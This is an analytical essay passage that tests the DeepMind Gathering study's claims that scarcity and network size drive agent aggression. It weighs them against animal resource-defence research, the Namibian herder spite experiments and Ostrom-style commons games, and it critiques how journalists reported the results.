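Leibo and colleagues wrote that Gathering "predicts that conflict may emerge from competition for scarce resources" and that conflict is less likely when resources are plentiful. In their plain-language account, they went further, comparing the agents to *homo economicus* and suggesting that such models could help people test policies, and understand and control economies, traffic systems and the environment. But in the paper they limit the model to cooperation that arises "by habit", which would exclude most of what a government or a traffic planner does on purpose.

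Journalists were more interested in the finding that agents with larger networks were more aggressive in Gathering. Business Standard, an Indian newspaper, introduced it with the words "Rather chillingly" and called these agents "more intelligent". Engadget's *DeepMind is using games to test AI aggression and cooperation* said that the agents became "more hostile as their computational power was increased". Both outlets also reported that larger networks cooperated more in Wolfpack and explained why. International Business Times' *Google's DeepMind tests AI vs AI to see if they become 'aggressive'* left out the network-size result for Gathering and reported only that smarter agents were more likely to cooperate, which would have given its readers the opposite impression.

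The researchers compared agents that had trained at different apple regrowth rates, but Engadget also wrote that agents grew more aggressive "as the fruit pile dwindled", as if they reacted to apples running out during a game. Evidence about animals and people mixes short-term scarcity, such as a fly missing a meal, with long-term scarcity, such as a herder living on poor land for years.

### Food worth defending

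Brown (1964), in *The Evolution of Diversity in Avian Territorial Systems*, proposed that animals fight over a resource only when they compete for it and it is *economically defendable*, meaning that an animal gains more by guarding it than it loses in time, energy, missed opportunities and risk of injury.

Brandt's cormorants get all their food from the sea, where no bird can guard a feeding area, so they defend only the nest and a few feet around it, no matter how scarce food is. Sage grouse had plenty of food in the places Brown discusses, so males had no reason to guard it for their young. Males still fought over positions on the display grounds where females choose mates, and dominant males accounted for 74% of 174 observed matings.

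For birds that feed and breed in one large territory, Brown expected the reason for defence to depend on both food and crowding:

| Food | Population | Main reason to defend |
|---|---|---|
| Plentiful | Sparse | Little or none |
| Plentiful | Dense | A place to breed |
| Scarce | Sparse | Food |
| Scarce | Medium to dense | Food and a place to breed |

Gathering has two players and nothing to compete for except apples, so it can test only the part of this table that concerns food.

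Biologists later turned the idea into a curve with two thresholds, described in *Integrating resource defence theory with a neural nonapeptide pathway*. Driving rivals away is not worthwhile below the lower threshold, where there is too little food, or above the upper one, where everyone can eat without fighting. *Resource defense and monopolization in a marked population of ruby-throated hummingbirds* adds another reason for the lower threshold, which is that when food is scarce, an animal needs an area too large to guard.

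Gathering has the upper threshold but hardly any lower one. In the apple-flow model, the value of a tag shrinks when apples become very scarce but never drops below zero, because an attacker loses only the apples it misses while attacking. A real fight uses energy whatever the food is worth. If each attack also used up one apple's worth of energy, firing would be worthwhile only when N_apple was between about 13.5 and 95. Slower regrowth also doesn't move the apple cells, so rivals are no harder to find when apples are scarce than when they are plentiful. The steady rise in firing that the 2017 researchers saw may therefore be partly due to the small map and to attacks that use no energy.

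Male fruit flies fought most over food patches of intermediate size. In *How Food Controls Aggression in Drosophila*, researchers watched more than 28 pairs of males at each patch size. Fighting increased as the patch grew from nothing to 707 square millimetres, about the area of a disc 3 centimetres across. It then fell gradually, and at 2,376 square millimetres it was significantly lower than at the peak. A larger patch also takes more guarding, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the amount of food from the effect of the area it covers.

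*Aggressive behaviours, food deprivation and the foraging gene* reports that flies kept without food for 24 hours made fewer wing threats and fenced less, although the researchers had expected them to take more risks. The researchers suggest that hunger may increase the drawbacks of fighting as well as the value of food.

In *Resource defense in a group-foraging context*, Dubois, Giraldeau and Grant (2003) point out that resource defence theory usually predicts that aggression peaks at intermediate food abundance, while game-theoretic models predict that it declines as food becomes more abundant. They built a model in which some animals find food clumps and others try to join them, and aggression always fell as clumps became more common. The 2017 curve fits their prediction better than it fits a peak, at least over the range of timers the researchers used.

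Where food lies can matter as much as how much there is. In *Population density, resource patterning and territoriality* (1981), male pygmy sunfish in aquaria set up territories at every population density when their prey sat in a central clump, but only at the intermediate density when the prey was scattered at random. According to *When population growth intensifies intergroup competition, female colobus monkeys free-ride less*, wild females were more likely to join fights between groups in the dry season, when patchy food that a group could monopolise was abundant. Yet in groups with few females, they were most active when such food was absent.

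Such contradictions are common. In *A Review of Ecological Determinants of Territoriality within Vertebrate Species*, Maher and Lott (2000) counted 20 ecological variables that researchers had linked to territorial behaviour. For many of these variables, some papers reported that animals became more territorial when the variable increased, and others when it decreased. Maher and Lott suggest that U-shaped relationships could explain both results, but say that most studies could not test this rigorously.

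In the fly experiment, fighting increased with patch size up to 707 square millimetres and decreased above it. Testing only the smaller patches would therefore suggest that food causes fighting, while testing only the larger ones would suggest that food prevents it. A narrow range of conditions could mislead in the same way in Gathering, so a test of the general claim needs timers set at values from abundance to near famine.

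### Herders in Namibia

The most direct evidence on scarcity and harm between people comes from *Resource Scarcity, Spite and Cooperation* (Prediger, Vollan and Herrmann, 2013), which reports experiments with 120 livestock herders who share grazing land in southern Namibia. Half lived where the land produced 400 to 800 kilograms of plant matter per hectare, and half where it produced less than 100. The two areas had almost the same population density, and all the herders were Nama, spoke the same language and practised the same religion.

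In the *joy-of-destruction* game, the researchers paired people anonymously and gave each 10 Namibian dollars, about a quarter of a day's wage locally. Each person could pay 1 dollar to destroy 5 of their partner's dollars. They played only once, so nobody could retaliate or build a reputation, and a person who cared only about money would never pay.

In the poor area, 40% of participants paid to destroy their partner's money, compared with 23.3% in the better area. The researchers describe this as twice as often, though the ratio is 1.7. Their test gave a one-sided p-value of 0.04, or about 0.08 for a two-sided test. The gap remained when they controlled for herd size, beliefs, and friends or relatives in the group.

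After choosing, each person said whether they expected the partner to destroy their money. The published percentages fit the following counts:

| | Poor area, destroyed money | Better area, destroyed money |
|---|---|---|
| Expected the partner to destroy | 14 of 15 | 11 of 16 |
| Did not expect it | 10 of 45 | 3 of 44 |
| Everyone | 24 of 60 | 14 of 60 |

About a quarter of people in each area expected an attack, so the herders on poor land were no more fearful. Most of the gap between the areas comes from people who expected no attack but attacked anyway. But the researchers did not pay people for accurate guesses, and some may have claimed to expect an attack to excuse their own.

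This result agrees with the 2017 claim about scarcity, but the cause must be different. A Gathering agent tags its rival because tagging gets the agent more apples. The herders gained nothing from destruction and lost a dollar, so the apple-flow model predicts no destruction in either area. Prediger and colleagues suggest that people may fear falling behind others when nobody can make the group richer.

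Scarcity did not reduce cooperation when the same herders played a public goods game. Each of three people chose how much of 10 dollars to put into a shared fund, which returned half of every contribution to each member. People in the poor area gave 4.73 dollars on average and people in the better area gave 4.45, a difference well within chance. Researchers who relied on a single measure such as the beam-use rate, and counted less aggression as more cooperation, would miss that people in the poor area were more spiteful but about as generous.

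The main weakness is that the study compares only two areas, so any other difference between them could have caused the gap. The researchers argue that soil type explains the difference in grazing and that few people move between areas, which makes it less likely that spiteful people had gathered on the poor land. In the abstract of the journal version, *Resource scarcity and antisocial behavior*, Prediger, Vollan and Herrmann (2014) say the results suggest a higher risk of conflict where resources are scarcer, if one reads destroying a partner's money as a tendency towards conflict.

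### Mixed evidence elsewhere

Prediger and colleagues cite several studies that link scarce resources to the outbreak of violent conflict in whole regions or countries. They warn that these studies cannot easily establish cause, because war can itself create shortages by driving farmers off their land.

They also describe Edward Miguel's study of rural Tanzania, where floods and droughts that ruined crops led to significantly more murders of elderly women from poor households. The killers were usually relatives, who accused the victims of witchcraft. Each death left a destitute household with one fewer person to feed, which is closer to tagging than the Namibian game is.

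Laboratory results on sharing are mixed. Prediger and colleagues cite two experiments in which people took less from a common resource when it was scarce, and one with Colombian water users in which severe shortages made people less cooperative. *How perceived scarcity predicted cooperation during early pandemic lockdown* reports that a shortage of material goods had no significant effect on cooperation. People who felt short of social and psychological wellbeing cooperated more, while those who felt short of freedom gave fewer time slots to a common cause. None of these experiments let people attack one another, so they test the claim about scarcity only indirectly.

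### Commons games with people who can talk

Janssen, Ostrom and their colleagues built a computer game for people that is more like the commons game of Perolat and colleagues than like Gathering. Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist, shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics for her work on how communities manage shared resources.

In the version that Janssen, Holahan and colleagues (2010) describe in *Lab Experiments for the Study of Social-Ecological Systems*, five students moved around a 29 by 29 grid and collected tokens worth 2 cents each. Tokens grew back faster when other tokens were nearby. A group that took everything at once would collect little more than the 210 tokens on the grid at the start, or $0.84 per person. A group that harvested optimally could collect 665 tokens in four minutes, or $2.66 per person.

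The researchers put 165 students in 33 groups, and each group played six periods. For three periods the students could talk, fine each other, or do both, and for the other three they could do neither. Half of the treatments started with the periods without talk or fines. A fine took two tokens from its target and one from its sender. Students talked by text chat before a period began.

Groups that started without talk or fines emptied the grid within about 90 seconds, and even faster in the second and third periods. Practice also made things worse for Perolat and colleagues' agents. Talk slowed the harvest and raised earnings significantly. Many groups agreed to pick nothing for a set time so that the tokens could regrow. When the chat ended, earnings did not drop significantly.

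When groups could fine but not talk, introducing fines after three unregulated periods significantly reduced the number of tokens they collected. People said they held back from fining because they feared retaliation, and those who were fined fined the sender back 13% of the time. Groups that could both talk and fine earned less once they lost both, and the researchers found that this happened in groups that had used fines. They think fining weakened the groups' agreements.

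This seems to contradict Perolat and colleagues, whose agents kept their apples from running out only when they had a beam. But the beam removes a picker for a while, whereas a person who pays a fine can keep picking. To compare the results properly, researchers would have to give people a beam.

The comparison with *homo economicus* is most defensible for strangers who cannot speak to each other, because people in these experiments behaved like that selfish actor only while they were isolated. Ostrom, in *Beyond Markets and States*, says that anonymous people who cannot communicate overharvest, and that talking reduces overharvesting even though game theory predicts that it should not. Janssen, in *A behavioral perspective on the governance of common resources*, concludes that a theory of selfish rational actors cannot explain the evidence, and that researchers must also account for trust,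 social norms and reputation.

Janssen (2010) writes in *Science paper*, a short post on his website, that the researchers are "not sure the precise reason" talk works. Allen Lee, one of the researchers, gives a hint in *Communication trumps penalties in new study of social-ecological systems* (2010), a university press release. He says that groups almost always made their own rules and cooperated, and failed only when one or two members ignored the rules.

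People also divided up resources by agreement. In *TURFS in the lab*, Janssen and Ostrom (2008) used an earlier version of the game and found that groups made informal rules when they could talk, although the resource stayed open to everyone. In *Effect of rule choice in dynamic interactive spatial commons*, Janssen, Goldstone and colleagues (2008) let people pay to replace open access with private property, and half of them did. In Perolat and colleagues' game, an agent could hold territory only by shooting whoever came near.

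The results with fines are also relevant to the hope of managing economies and traffic. Fines raised the group's gross earnings in earlier, simpler commons experiments but lowered them in the game with space and time. Janssen and colleagues conclude that researchers should be careful when generalising from the laboratory to policy. If a more realistic game can reverse a result among real people, planners have little reason to trust an economic forecast based on two memoryless agents on a grid. Such a model may still suggest which interventions to test on people.

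### Would talk change the effect of scarcity?

No experiment above varied both scarcity and talk, but the apple-flow model suggests what might happen if two Gathering players could make a deal. At N_apple = 8, where apples are plentiful, two peaceful players each collect 300 more apples per 1,000 steps than two who fight, and neither gains by breaking the peace. At N_apple = 20, peaceful players each collect only 50 more, and a player gains 150 by breaking the peace against a peaceful rival. Players would therefore find a deal easiest to keep when apples are plentiful, which is also when they need one least. Talk might reduce firing at every level of scarcity and still leave more firing on scarce maps than on rich ones.

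Ostrom's view of real communities suggests that scarcity can lead to cooperation rather than aggression. According to Prediger and colleagues, she argued that people have little reason to organise while a resource is abundant, and that they work out rules only after they have experienced scarcity. Her argument applies best to resources that people can destroy by overuse. Players cannot deplete the apples in Gathering, so they have no reason to work together to protect them.

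Enforcement may also weaken as resources run short. In two experiments in *When resources run short* (2026), people could spend tokens to punish someone who had treated a third person unfairly. Those who experienced scarcity punished less, and the effect was still there two months later. Scarcity could thus give a community a stronger motive to make rules but less will to enforce them. Agents can also gain from something like enforcement. In *Gossip Agents*, a reward for good reputation more than doubled returns and reduced tagging, but that experiment did not vary the apple supply.

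*The importance of cognitive diversity for sustaining the commons* already provides a suitable design. Groups of four people harvested tokens on a 20-by-20 grid for six rounds of three minutes. Some groups began with fast regrowth and switched to slow regrowth after three rounds, and others did the reverse. The researchers designed the experiment to measure how well groups harvested together, but they could adapt it to study aggression by giving everyone a beam and letting half the groups talk. They could then count attacks under each regrowth rate and see whether agreements between players reduced the difference.

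### Hidden units and intelligence

Few of these studies measured how capable their animals or people were, so they offer little direct evidence on the capacity claim. One exception, *The importance of cognitive diversity for sustaining the commons*, found that groups with higher general and social intelligence had better harvests, but this result does not show how intelligence affects attacks. Fruit flies fight over food and adjust how much they fight to the size of the patch, so this sort of aggression does not require much intelligence. But flies inherit much of their fighting behaviour, while DQN agents have to learn all of theirs.

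Adding hidden units does not give a DQN a memory, a language or any idea of what another player intends. The students who did best in the commons game agreed to wait, kept track of time, remembered the agreement and noticed who broke it. An agent with the 2017 design could do none of this at any network size, so Business Standard's phrase "more intelligent" implies a much bigger change than the researchers made.

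The researchers' explanation, that extra units help with whichever behaviour is harder, also gives no general reason to expect smarter agents to be more aggressive. Leibo and colleagues suggest asking which game better describes a real situation. The students' commons looks more like Wolfpack than Gathering because cooperation was the harder behaviour. Groups that could not talk stripped the grid without trying to coordinate, while restraint took planning. On that reading, greater capacity should help people cooperate over a shared resource, provided they can use that capacity to reach an agreement.
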